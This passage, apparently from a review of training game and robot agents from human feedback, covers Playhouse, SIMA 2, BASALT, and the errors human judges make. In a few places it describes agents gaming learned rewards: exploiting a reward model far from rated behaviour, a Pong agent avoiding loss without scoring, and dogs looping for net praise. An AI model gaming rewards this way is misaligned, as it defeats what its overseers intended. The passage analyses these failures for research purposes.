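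In two Atari games that require long exploration, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In most of these experiments, a program that knew the game's score gave the preferences, so the saving for real people may differ. Training on preferences after demonstrations doesn't always help. In Private Eye, it made the agent much worse than imitation alone, unless the researchers also used automatic labels that favoured expert play.

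After cloning, the Playhouse agent practises in rooms rebuilt from recordings, where the setter's recorded actions are replayed. The reward model estimates the utility at each step, and the change from the previous step is the reward. This takes no further human time, so the agent can practise far more than anyone could watch.

A replayed setter can't answer questions, and presumably it can't adjust its timing either, so it may give the next instruction while the agent is still looking for the duck. The agent also practises only requests that someone has already made.

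To get round these limits, the team also trained setter agents to imitate human setters, then used them to instruct the agent in training. This only works if their requests make sense, are possible in the current room and vary enough to be useful. In live evaluation, agents trained with imitation setters did about as well as agents trained with replayed ones. They also did as well on an easier set of recorded scenarios, but worse on scenarios where people had tried to challenge the agent. The imitation setters may have given too few difficult instructions.

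The reinforcement learning part resembles cloning with a different weight on each action. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}=-\sum_t \hat A_t\,\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t}),\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,$$

where V<sub>t</sub> is the network's own prediction of the future reward from step t. Cloning makes every recorded human action more likely. This loss makes the agent's own action more likely if it turned out better than predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. If the network had predicted 0.5 and lifting the duck brings 0.8 with nothing more to come, Â is 0.3. In COACH the trainer's feedback takes the place of Â, while here the agent has to calculate it from the reward model's output and its own predictions.

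Cloning continues throughout this stage. Each training batch contains 96 sequences of 50 steps from recordings of two people playing, and another 96 from practice with replayed setters. The full loss is

$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}^{\text{move}}+5\,\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}^{\text{speech}}+\mathcal L_{\text{match}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{move}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{speech}}+\mathcal L_{V}+0.001\,D .
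$$

BC stands for behavioural cloning, the "match" term trains the agent to match images to words, and the V term trains its predictions of future reward. The last term, D, penalises the agent only for departing from the cloned policy's choices about when to speak. The team found that no other part of the policy needed this penalty.

The cloning term has twice the weight of the reinforcement term for movement and 50 times the weight for speech. These ratios don't translate directly into influence, since the losses have different natural sizes, but the design clearly keeps the agent's speech closer to human recordings than it keeps its movement. That may have limited what the agent could learn about answering questions.

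Continued cloning probably also keeps the agent's behaviour close to what the reward model can score reliably. If the agent behaves very differently from anything raters have seen, it may find ways of earning reward that no rater would approve.

### New judgements for a changed agent

DeepMind's team calls its reward model *local* because its estimates are useful only near the behaviour that people have judged. Training moves the policy away from that behaviour. The main Playhouse agent learned from a single round of judgements, none of which were about its own behaviour.

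In the tower-building experiment, each round of training improved the agent. The team collected judgements of the cloned agent and then of the improved one, and for the second round it trained the reward model on both sets. The reward model and the agent both started again from the cloned parameters, so the second agent did not directly carry over the first one's habits, though it did benefit from the judgements of the first one's mistakes.

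For Atari, Christiano and colleagues collected judgements throughout training. They began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent and trained the reward model on them before the agent started learning, so that the agent wouldn't learn bad habits from an untrained reward model. They then collected more comparisons at a gradually falling rate, which dropped by about half when the agent's training time doubled. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score.

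Ibarz and colleagues followed a similar schedule, with 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more spread over 50 million steps. Atari comparisons are quick, so researchers can ask for a few more whenever the agent changes, but each new round in the Playhouse required recording and marking tens of thousands of new episodes. DeepMind's team left open how much new data each round needs and how best to alternate between training and collecting judgements.

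## What do agents learn differently?

DeepMind's team trained three Playhouse agents that can be compared directly: a *cloned* agent, a *judgement-trained* agent that went on to practise with rewards from the reward model, and a *script-trained* agent that practised the six scripted tests with rewards from the tests' own code.

The script-trained agent did well on its six tests but scored poorly on the 162 recorded scenarios of deliberately difficult requests. On those scenarios, the judgement-trained agent succeeded significantly more often than the cloned agent, both at carrying out instructions and at answering questions.

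In live evaluation, people said that the judgement-trained agent had succeeded at 89% of their requests, again significantly more than the cloned agent. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people in the solver's role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent therefore failed roughly three times as often as a person.

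### What judged practice added to cloning

On the scripted placement test ("Put X next to Y"), the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Practising for judged reward roughly doubled its success rate, although the agent never received a reward from the test's own code. This fits the weakness of cloning described earlier, because cloning gives no extra weight to the few decisive moments that raters tend to mark.

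A larger network didn't close the gap either. The judgement-trained agent, with 71 million parameters, beat a cloned agent with 165 million on both the scripted tests and the recorded scenarios. The team also trained both kinds of agent at four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters. Judged practice helped at every size, and larger judgement-trained agents did better than smaller ones. However, the team enlarged the reward model along with the agent, so more accurate rewards may partly explain the larger agents' better results.

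The agent's predicted reward rose throughout training. It was about as high on held-out recordings as on recordings the agent had practised on, so the agent had learned more than how to handle particular episodes.

The recorded scenarios may exaggerate the improvement somewhat. The team found some of them by looking for moments when a person took over from a failing agent trained by cloning, so the set probably contains many requests that a cloned agent got wrong. Live evaluation has the opposite bias, because people gave weaker agents easier instructions. The judgement-trained agent did better on both, so the improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

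The judgement-trained agent also succeeded faster, both in the recorded scenarios and in live sessions, where the difference was clearest for physical instructions. The raters' rules didn't mention speed, but the agent had two incentives to do the task promptly that cloning doesn't provide: negative marks for irrelevant behaviour and a discount on later rewards.

Training on human judgements helped agents less with answering questions than with moving and handling objects. The low weight on reinforcement for speech may be partly responsible, but the team didn't test whether different weights would help. They suggested borrowing ideas from research on dialogue agents.

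### Two rounds of building towers

In the tower-building trial, setters asked for towers made of particular objects or built in particular places. After two rounds of human judgements, covering 55,000 and then 66,000 episodes, the agent scored higher than people on tower-building scenarios kept out of training.

This shows that learning from human judgements doesn't limit an agent to the skill of the people it copied. A rater can recognise a good tower without being able to build one quickly with a keyboard and mouse. But it took a lot of data. If these episodes lasted the usual five minutes, the two rounds contain about 10,000 hours of play, all on one kind of task.

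We can't tell from the trial how much it mattered that the second batch of judgements was about the improved agent. The second reward model learned from all 121,000 episodes, compared with 55,000 for the first, so the extra data might explain the second improvement. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed another 66,000 judged episodes of the original cloned agent. The paper also mentions preliminary experiments on naming objects, a question-answering task. The sentence about them is garbled, but the results seem to have been weaker.

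### Six tasks against thousands of instructions

The script-trained agent could have failed because it practised a narrow range of tasks, even if every reward had been correct. It practised six tasks with computer-generated wording, while the judgement-trained agent practised thousands of different instructions in people's own words. The team's explanation is also that the script-trained agent presumably couldn't generalise to the variety of requests in the scenarios. Its failure therefore doesn't show that people's judgements make a better reward than code.

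The tests also favoured the judgement-trained agent. Although each agent took an unfamiliar test, only the script-trained agent had to do unfamiliar kinds of task. Each of the six scripted tests matches one of the 25 prompts given to human setters, so the judgement-trained agent had practised tasks similar to all six. The recorded scenarios, however, included many kinds of request that the script-trained agent had never practised, such as building a tower.

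A fair test of the reward source would hold the instructions fixed. For example, researchers could train two agents on the six scripted tasks, one with rewards from code and the other with rewards from the reward model, and then test both on the 162 scenarios. If both did badly, the narrow range of training tasks would be the cause. The tower-building agents could have provided similar evidence, because they were trained on a narrow task with rewards based on human judgements, but the team tested them only on towers.

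The original comparison is still useful for deciding how to train a Playhouse agent. Nobody had coded rewards for thousands of free-form instructions, and one reward model could score them all. Human judgement made it practical to train on a wide range of tasks, which may be its main advantage. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent learns more from a reward based on human judgements than from a correct coded reward for the same request.

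### SIMA 2: coded rewards on many tasks

*SIMA 2* trained an agent with coded rewards on a much wider range of tasks. The agent earned rewards for completing tasks that code could check and for correctly answering questions about what was on the screen. Some tasks had extra rewards to make the agent follow instructions more closely and be easier to control.

*SIMA 2* reports that the agent's automatic scores and its scores from human raters both roughly doubled compared with the original SIMA agent. If coded rewards only taught agents to pass coded tests, we would expect the automatic scores to have risen much more. The human-rated tasks were ones that the team couldn't easily check with code, so the agent is unlikely to have practised them directly. This result is very different from that of the script-trained Playhouse agent, and the contrast suggests that the Playhouse agent's problem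 was having only six tasks.

The comparison has its own confound, because SIMA 2 also has a new base model. The original agent learned language from scratch and knew only the vocabulary of its training recordings. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini, and can work out that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one. That kind of understanding would help on both human-rated and automatic tests, whatever the source of reward.

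Gemini's general knowledge isn't enough by itself. Without training on game actions, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the coded tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. But we can't separate what SIMA 2 gained from the demonstrations from what it gained by practising for coded rewards using these results. The most useful comparison would be of the agent's performance on the human-rated tasks before and after that practice.

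The team does separate these two stages in its tests of what the agent forgot. The percentages below are changes relative to the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After demonstrations | After demonstrations and practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Most of the loss in mathematics and science happened before the agent practised for rewards. This practice then lowered two of the three scores slightly further and raised the third. The team considers the losses modest.

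SIMA 2 came close to human performance at interacting with things and managing objects, but was further behind in gathering resources and in combat. To hunt a deer in the game Valheim, for example, the agent usually has to creep up from downwind, attack quickly, and chase the deer if it escapes. More accurate rewards might not help much with this, because the agent also has to aim and react fast enough.

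The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games kept out of its training. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while the original SIMA agent completed two. First-time players succeeded in about 19% of attempts at a sample of 16 of these tasks, though the team warns against comparing people and agents too closely, because they failed in different ways. The other game, ASKA, is a better test of whether skills transfer, because it became available only in June 2024, whereas Gemini had already learned about Minecraft from its general training data. SIMA 2 beat the original agent in ASKA too, by more than ten percentage points.

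### Behaviour that the game's score doesn't reward

Human judgement makes a clearer difference when people want something that the game's score ignores or discourages. In the racing game Enduro, the score rewards overtaking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* instead trained an agent to stay level with the other cars, using human choices between pairs of clips. After about 1,300 choices and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. An independent reproduction, published on GitHub as *learning from human preferences*, also trained an agent to do this from human choices.

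The 2017 team also taught simulated robots two unusual movements. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 choices. Hopper, which has a single leg, learned to do backflips after 900, and it landed upright each time and could repeat the movement. The choices took less than an hour of human time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

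Code could reward a backflip too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports spending two hours on this reward function:

$$R = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s).$$

Here b is how fast the robot rotates backwards, h is its height, v measures how hard its joints are working, and s is how fast it moves backwards. The formula mainly rewards fast backward rotation, with a bonus for doing it high off the ground. It has no term for a clean landing. The robot learned to backflip, but OpenAI thought its backflip was much less elegant than that of the robot trained on people's choices.

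People's judgement wasn't essential for getting a backflip, but using it was quicker and produced a better-looking one. This evidence is informal, because the researchers who wanted these behaviours also provided the feedback and judged the results, and they present videos rather than success rates.

Later researchers taught Hopper to rotate twice in each jump. A single moment doesn't show whether the robot is on its first or second rotation, so a reward model has to consider what happened before. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a reward model that does this. With 300 human choices, its agent learned the double backflip, while an agent whose reward depended only on the current moment failed. Both agents were trained on human feedback, so the different results came from the form of the reward model.

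The instructions given to raters can also matter. The 2017 team asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant was standing upright. The agent trained on their choices did significantly better than one trained on choices generated from the task's coded reward. That reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than people's judgements.

People's judgements have a less consistent effect where a good score already exists. In the standard robot tasks, the 2017 agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, using 700 human choices per task. Results in Atari varied, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* says the method failed completely in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

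### Choosing one route out of three

Competent players may play a game in different ways, and a designer may want an agent to play in only one of them. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, studied a small case of this in Bleeding Edge, a console game in which two teams of four fight. At the start of a match, players cross an island to one of three jump pads, each of which launches them to a different part of the map. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

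The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play. It reached a pad in 56% of attempts and, like people, used all three. They then trained it further on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad. This raised the success rate to 89%, but the agent still had no strong preference among the pads because it had not learned which one the researchers wanted.

To teach the agent to reach a chosen pad, the researchers had it make 2,400 attempts and trained a reward model on comparisons among 1,000 of them. The comparisons followed a written rule that ranked attempts reaching the chosen pad first, those reaching another pad second, and those reaching none last, with faster attempts ranked higher within each group. After training on about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted the rule's choices on other attempts more than 90% of the time. The researchers estimate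 that a person could have made that many comparisons in under an hour.

The agent then practised for about a day, or 9,600 attempts, using the reward model's scores. It learned to use the left pad consistently, but succeeded only about 40% of the time with the right pad, which should have been just as easy. The researchers traced this to the agent's habits before practice. Players start at one of four points, two of them on the right-hand side. Before practice, only 1% of the attempts that reached the right pad had started on that side, so the agent almost never earned a high reward in the half of its practice attempts that started there.

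They solved this by having the agent, before practice, clone the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest. This made the desired route more common from the start, so practice could strengthen it. With this extra step, the agent learned to use the right pad reliably within the same training time.

A program could have rewarded the correct pad directly, so this experiment doesn't show any advantage of human judgement over code. It better shows the limits of practice, which did little to teach the agent a route it almost never took. Judged practice in the Playhouse may likewise have worked best on things the cloned agent already did sometimes.

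### What won in Minecraft

The 2022 BASALT contest organisers supplied a cloning baseline. It started from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos, and was then trained to copy human recordings of each task. The table gives the normalised skill scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* for the main entries and the reference players.

| Player | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
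| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human 2 | Expert player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | Expert player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts and learned detectors | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded moments | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Cloning with more weight on rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
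| Baseline | Cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and learning from preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and learning from preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The paper's text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09. The four scores in its table add up to 2.91 and average 0.73.)

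GoUp won by a wide margin, but its score was still closer to the baseline's than to the weaker human player's. Its largest leads were on the waterfall and house tasks, where a programmer can write out much of the work step by step. For the house, the team wrote fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors, and a program chose the next sequence based on what was on the screen. The agent used a version of VPT to walk around and detectors to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. The team labelled about 26,000 images by hand to train the detectors.

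As with the previous year's winner, the labels described pictures, not behaviour, so GoUp came first without training on anyone's judgement of its attempts.

The runner-up, UniTeam, had its agent search human recordings during play for the moment most similar to its current situation and copy what the person did next. The agent searched again when the two situations became too different or after 128 steps. In third place, voggite changed cloning to give rare actions more weight. It also wrote rules for actions that begin a new stage of the task. For example, after emptying the water bucket, the agent should climb down and find a view.

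Rules like these help with another weakness of the baseline. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that the cloned VPT agent struggled with longer plans because it had access to only a short stretch of the past. VPT's memory covers 128 frames, or a little over six seconds of play, so an agent that makes a waterfall and then walks for ten seconds has no direct record of having made it.

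KAIROS and KABasalt came closest to what the organisers had hoped to encourage. KAIROS's agent copied demonstrations and also learned a reward model from people's choices between videos of its own attempts. KABasalt planned to train a reward model on preferences after an initial imitation stage, but spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software. They finished 0.04 and 0.06 points below the baseline, which are small gaps compared with the baseline's lead of 1.03 over random actions. KAIROS also scored higher than the baseline on two of the four tasks. Preference learning therefore probably made little difference in either direction.

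When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, each could use at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one graphics card to cover all four tasks, whereas the Playhouse reward model learned from marks on about 30,000 hours of recordings. So the contest shows that preference learning didn't work well with little feedback, little computing time and unfinished tools, not that it can't work in Minecraft.

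KAIROS's winning 2021 entry, like GoUp's, combined hand-written and learned parts. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), people rated this kind of agent above both a fully hand-written agent and a cloned one. It was well behind human players at doing the tasks but almost level with them on speed. People also rated it more human-like than the cloned agent, even though the cloned agent had learned everything from human play. The paper reports a skill rating 5.3% above the hand-written agent's and 25.6% above the cloned agent's, but the order is more meaningful than the percentages because skill ratings have no natural zero.

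Human judges also noticed weaknesses that a simple success check would miss, such as GoUp's poor waterfall sites and pictures. In the cave task, GoUp's agent could find areas where caves were likely but often failed to find the cave itself, and *BEDD* suggests that its cave detector may have caused this. No agent outperformed the human players on any quality the judges compared.

### Minecraft agents since 2022

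Human judges don't seem to have ranked any newer agent on the BASALT tasks. Researchers have kept using the tasks, but mostly with automatic or fixed measures of success. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a follow-up to UniTeam's entry, includes human ratings, but they are from the 2022 contest.

In another follow-up, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to recognise caves. They counted an attempt as a success if the classifier detected a cave for more than five seconds in a row, and checked some unusual cases manually. The search-based agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 15% to 30% for cloned VPT agents of different sizes. The researchers also removed the action that ends an episode, so their agents no longer had to recognise that they had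 finished.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026) evaluates a newer agent called Mirror on the cave and waterfall tasks, using world seeds from the 2022 contest. Mirror plans by predicting video of what should happen next. To compare methods fairly, the paper replaces human preferences with fixed criteria. An agent succeeds at the cave task by entering a cave or ravine, and at the waterfall task by placing the water and ending the episode with the waterfall in view. It can pass the waterfall task even if the waterfall is in an ugly spot and the picture is badly framed, the same faults that human judges found in GoUp's work.

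People still judge Minecraft agents on other tasks. For *MineExplorer* (2026), they watched videos of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether it had completed each step of a task, and rated its overall performance. The researchers used these judgements to check whether their rule-based scores agreed with people. The 2022 ranking therefore remains the best evidence of how people compare agents on BASALT's tasks, but it doesn't show how far behind human players an agent from 2026 would be.

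## Where do human judges go wrong?

Human judges mark good attempts as failures, mark bad ones as successes, and sometimes can't decide which of two attempts is better. This happens even when the agent hasn't learned to look successful without succeeding, which is a separate problem. Some errors are slips, while others come from vague requests, standards that change with the agent's skill, or researchers misreading what a judge meant.

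### A hundred attempts marked as failures

In DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, raters pass or fail recorded attempts at fixed Playhouse requests. The average human player scored only about 73%, while experts scored close to 100%. To explain the gap, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reviewed a random sample of 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. It attributed 59 to mistakes by the players and 41 to mistakes by the raters.

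| Source of the error | What happened | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| Rater | Was too strict about what counted | 15 |
| Rater | Failed an ambiguous attempt | 15 |

Most of the ambiguity was about colours and numbers. People disagreed about shades of pink and off-white, and about how many objects a room contained when some were out of sight. Strict raters failed players for typing an unnecessary chat message, or for making a row with a potted plant lying on its side.

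Only the 11 mistakes are clearly errors. The reviewers thought it too strict to fail a row because of a fallen plant, but a person who had asked for that row might well have agreed with the rater. Both the rater and the reviewers were guessing what the setter would have accepted.

The players' errors matter too, because researchers measure agents against human scores. The team wrote that its agents appeared to have reached average human performance on this suite. But a quarter of the failures it reviewed came from people who hadn't tried, so that average is easier to match than it sounds.

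The review covered only attempts marked as failures, so it can't show how often raters passed bad attempts. But if players failed 27% of the time and raters were responsible for 41% of those failures, raters wrongly failed roughly 11% of all attempts. Without those errors, the average player would have scored about 84%.

### What 90% accuracy does to a score

The team also checks its raters with *reference episodes*, recordings with a known correct verdict that it mixes at random into their work. Raters had close to 90% *balanced accuracy* on these. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of real successes that raters pass, *s*, and the share of real failures that they fail, *f*. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, its measured rate is

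$$\text{measured} = s\,p + (1-f)(1-p) = (1-f) + (s+f-1)\,p .$$

Balanced accuracy is (*s* + *f*)/2, so at 90% the multiplier on *p* is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The measured gap between two agents is therefore a fifth smaller than the true gap, however the errors divide between the two kinds. For example, if *s* and *f* are both 90%, agents that actually succeed 60% and 70% of the time score 58% and 66%.

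The better agent still scores higher if raters make errors at the same rates for both agents. The experts' results suggest that the rates aren't quite the same. If raters marked 10% of all good attempts as failures, even a perfect player would score only 90%, yet experts got close to 100%. Raters presumably make few mistakes about a neatly finished task and more about an untidy one. An untidy agent would then lose more points to rater error, which could make the gap between it and a neat agent look larger than it is.

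DeepMind's team concluded that rating errors add little variance to its results. That seems right for ranking agents, because random errors largely average out over 1,600 verdicts. The agents' percentage scores are less certain. In all three rows below, the raters' balanced accuracy is 90% and the measured score is 73%, but the true success rates are very different.

| Real successes passed | Real failures failed | True success rate behind a score of 73% |
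| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 82% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 82% | 98% | 89% |

Researchers can correct a score with the formula above if they know both rates, but balanced accuracy alone isn't enough. Reference episodes need a definite right answer, so they exclude ambiguous cases such as a dispute over off-white. Judges may therefore be less than 90% accurate on ordinary recordings.

Some verdicts mislead even when the rater makes no mistake. The team trained one agent without vision, and it answered questions reasonably well but failed almost every instruction to do something. Many questions have only a few plausible answers, and a rater has to mark a correct "yes" as correct even if the agent can't see the room. Repeating the question helps, because an agent that is guessing will probably give different answers across its ten attempts at a scenario. The team left a score that penalises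 guessing for later work.

### When do extra raters help?

Adding raters is the obvious remedy for slips. If each of five raters is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9^4)(0.1) + 10(0.9^3)(0.1^2) \approx 0.991 .$$

With verdicts this accurate, a gap between two agents shrinks by less than 2%, compared with 20% for a single rater.

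Adding raters doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose half of that 10% error rate comes from recordings that every rater misreads in the same way, perhaps because an object is hidden from the camera. Five raters would then be right about 95% of the time, and 50 would do hardly any better. If people are evenly split over whether a vase is pink, the majority verdict depends on which raters happen to be chosen. Researchers can at least tell from a three-to-two vote that the case is doubtful, which they couldn't tell from a single rater's verdict.

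Extra raters can also be a poor use of a limited budget. Take two agents with true success rates of 60% and 65%, and enough money for 1,600 verdicts on each:

| How the verdicts are used | Expected measured gap | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater on each of 1,600 attempts | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Five raters on each of 320 attempts | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic when an agent repeats the same scenario. Under these assumptions, one rater per attempt is clearly better for finding out which agent is ahead, because it covers more attempts and so reduces the effect of luck in the agents' behaviour. Five raters per attempt are better for reporting an accurate success rate or deciding whether a particular attempt succeeded.

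Most of the recordings used to train the reward model in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had only one rater, so the team couldn't find slips in them by comparing raters. But the reward model combines marks from similar moments in different recordings, so occasional slips mainly shrink its rewards. A habit most raters share does more damage. If they regularly mark a fallen plant as a mistake, the model will learn to penalise fallen plants, whether or not the setter cares about them.

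### Draws and careless answers

Judges in the BASALT contests compared two Minecraft players and could call a draw. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, they did so in 80% of answers in 2021. The rate was much lower in 2022, but varied by task:

| Task in 2022 | Answers | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a cave | 722 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 31% |
| Pen a pair of animals | 914 | 44% |
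| Build a house | 731 | 44% |

A draw can be the right answer, as when two agents both wander around for three minutes without finding a cave. In 2021, the entries' normalised scores for the house task all lay between −0.12 and 0.18, whereas their waterfall scores ranged from −0.76 to 2.81. Shah and colleagues report that little progress was made on houses that year, which would explain many draws. However, the scores came from the same judges, so they would also have bunched together if the judges had called draws to save effort.

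Better agents probably account for part of the fall in draws, but the change of judges and the required written reasons may have contributed too. Showing the 2021 videos to judges recruited in the 2022 way would help separate these causes. The organisers collected more answers for the less decisive tasks.

The written reasons helped the organisers remove careless answers. *BEDD* mentions workers who gave the same answer to every task. The organisers didn't run a comparison without written reasons, so we don't know whether writing them also made judges more careful.

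*BEDD* also recommends including an agent that acts at random and checking its results on each question. It should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, because an agent that achieves nothing also damages little. In 2022 the random agent finished last overall and the two human experts finished first, so the judges as a group could tell very good play from very bad. This doesn't show that they could reliably separate two mediocre agents, which is harder.

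The specific questions make judges less likely to overlook a failure because another feature is impressive, as GoUp's badly placed waterfalls showed. It is less clear that they make judges more decisive. The animal pen task had the most questions about concrete achievements, such as whether the pen held two animals of the same kind, but also the highest draw rate. This may be because the task produced more pairs of equally bad attempts.

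Judges may also have missed things by not watching the videos in full. They spent an average of 6.3 minutes comparing a pair of houses, but human players took about 6.5 minutes to build one, so two such videos would last 13 minutes at normal speed. Unless the agents finished much sooner, many judges must have skimmed or sped up the videos. They could still easily see a finished roof this way, but might miss a single blow to a villager. The entry quiz wouldn't have prevented this, since it tested knowledge of Minecraft and required only 65% of the boxes to be right.

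### Were the judges too kind?

*BEDD* classified the tone of the judges' written reasons and found that even in comparisons involving the random agent, 63% were positive and 28% were negative. When the pair included a human expert, about 92% were positive. The paper suggests that judges may have been kind because they knew the videos came from players in a contest.

Positive comments are weak evidence of leniency, because the judges were explaining why one player was better and may only have been describing the winner. A single label for tone also can't capture a mixed comment, such as one in which a judge said the winner had met every requirement but complained that the loser had achieved nothing and moved like a bot.

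Leniency would also do little harm to the ranking, because a judge who is equally generous to both players still has to choose one or call a draw. It distorts pass-or-fail verdicts more, because a generous judge directly raises an agent's success rate. In the Playhouse review, the raters' known errors were from being too strict, but the team had checked only episodes marked as failures, so it could not have found undeserved passes.

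### Standards that follow the agent

In DeepMind's live evaluations, people chose their own instructions and gave somewhat easier ones to weaker agents, which makes the gap between agents look smaller than it is. In an invented example, a strong agent succeeds at 95% of easy requests and 65% of hard ones, while a weak agent succeeds at 85% and 45%. If half of each agent's requests are easy, the agents score 80% and 65%. If people notice the weak agent struggling and make 60% of its requests easy, its score rises to 69%, and the gap falls from 15 points to 11.

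*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* doesn't give the size of the real effect. The Standardised Test Suite removes this bias by giving every agent the same requests, but raters can still judge the same behaviour differently.

MacGlashan and colleagues found such a change in standards in the virtual-dog experiment described earlier. People tended to praise a mediocre step if the dog had been behaving badly, but criticise it if the dog had been doing all right. A third group saw a dog that had already been taking the best route, and gave the step −10.8 on average, which wasn't significantly different from the −18.3 given by the "all right" group. People therefore seem to have judged mainly whether the step was an improvement, rather than how far it fell below the dog's usual standard.

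Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly just because they get tired. Tiredness can't easily explain this result, because every group trained its dog for just three short episodes. But the researchers had told participants how good their dog was and shown them examples, which may have made the effect stronger than it would be for a rater watching unlabelled recordings.

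If Playhouse raters behave in the same way, they might mark a clumsy grasp as progress for a poor agent and ignore it in a better one. The reward model's training data would then contain conflicting examples. The written rules should limit this by requiring raters to judge progress towards the instruction, not improvement over the agent's past behaviour. Side-by-side comparisons also help, because the judge can compare one attempt with the other instead of with a remembered standard.

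### Praise that isn't meant as a reward

Researchers can also misinterpret a judge's sensible feedback. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person watched 24 single steps by different dogs and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

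The researchers then checked whether a dog could collect more reward than punishment by walking in a circle. For 36 of the 39 participants, it could. The researchers had asked participants how much a treat is worth compared with a scolding, instead of assuming it, so walking in circles was worthwhile by most participants' own account. For example, 35 of them thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

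The participants probably meant their feedback as information rather than reward. Ho and colleagues argue that people use praise to say "that was correct" and expect the learner to work out the intended behaviour. The kind of feedback made little difference. When the scale offered only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that let the learner gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions. With only scolding and praise, 35 of 40 did.

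About 15 participants closely followed this pattern, praising correct steps and punishing wrong ones. A learner that treats their feedback as "right" or "wrong" can learn the route. The looping agents described earlier are the fault of a designer who adds up the praise as reward.

Another 16 participants used a strategy that is harder to defend, praising any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. A learner that took praise to mean "correct" would conclude that walking back was right. Most of these participants had understood the task, since only five failed to mention the house when describing the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, and would have taught the direction later.

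People do adjust their feedback when they train one learner for longer, but often not enough. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people each trained a single dog, whose improvement was programmed in advance, over eight simulated days. Their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its real ability, and they gave smaller rewards for correct steps as it improved. Yet when the dog walked in a loop on the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave it more reward than punishment.

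Telling judges to avoid such loops would require them to predict how a learning algorithm might add up their feedback. Choosing an algorithm that fits what they mean seems more practical, and TAMER and COACH try to do this in different ways. Playhouse raters can mark backward steps as well as forward ones, which is a further safeguard only if they notice both.

### Useful steps that look like mistakes

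A rater who marks progress moment by moment can judge each moment correctly and still discourage a good plan, as in the earlier example of tipping out a toy box to reach a duck.

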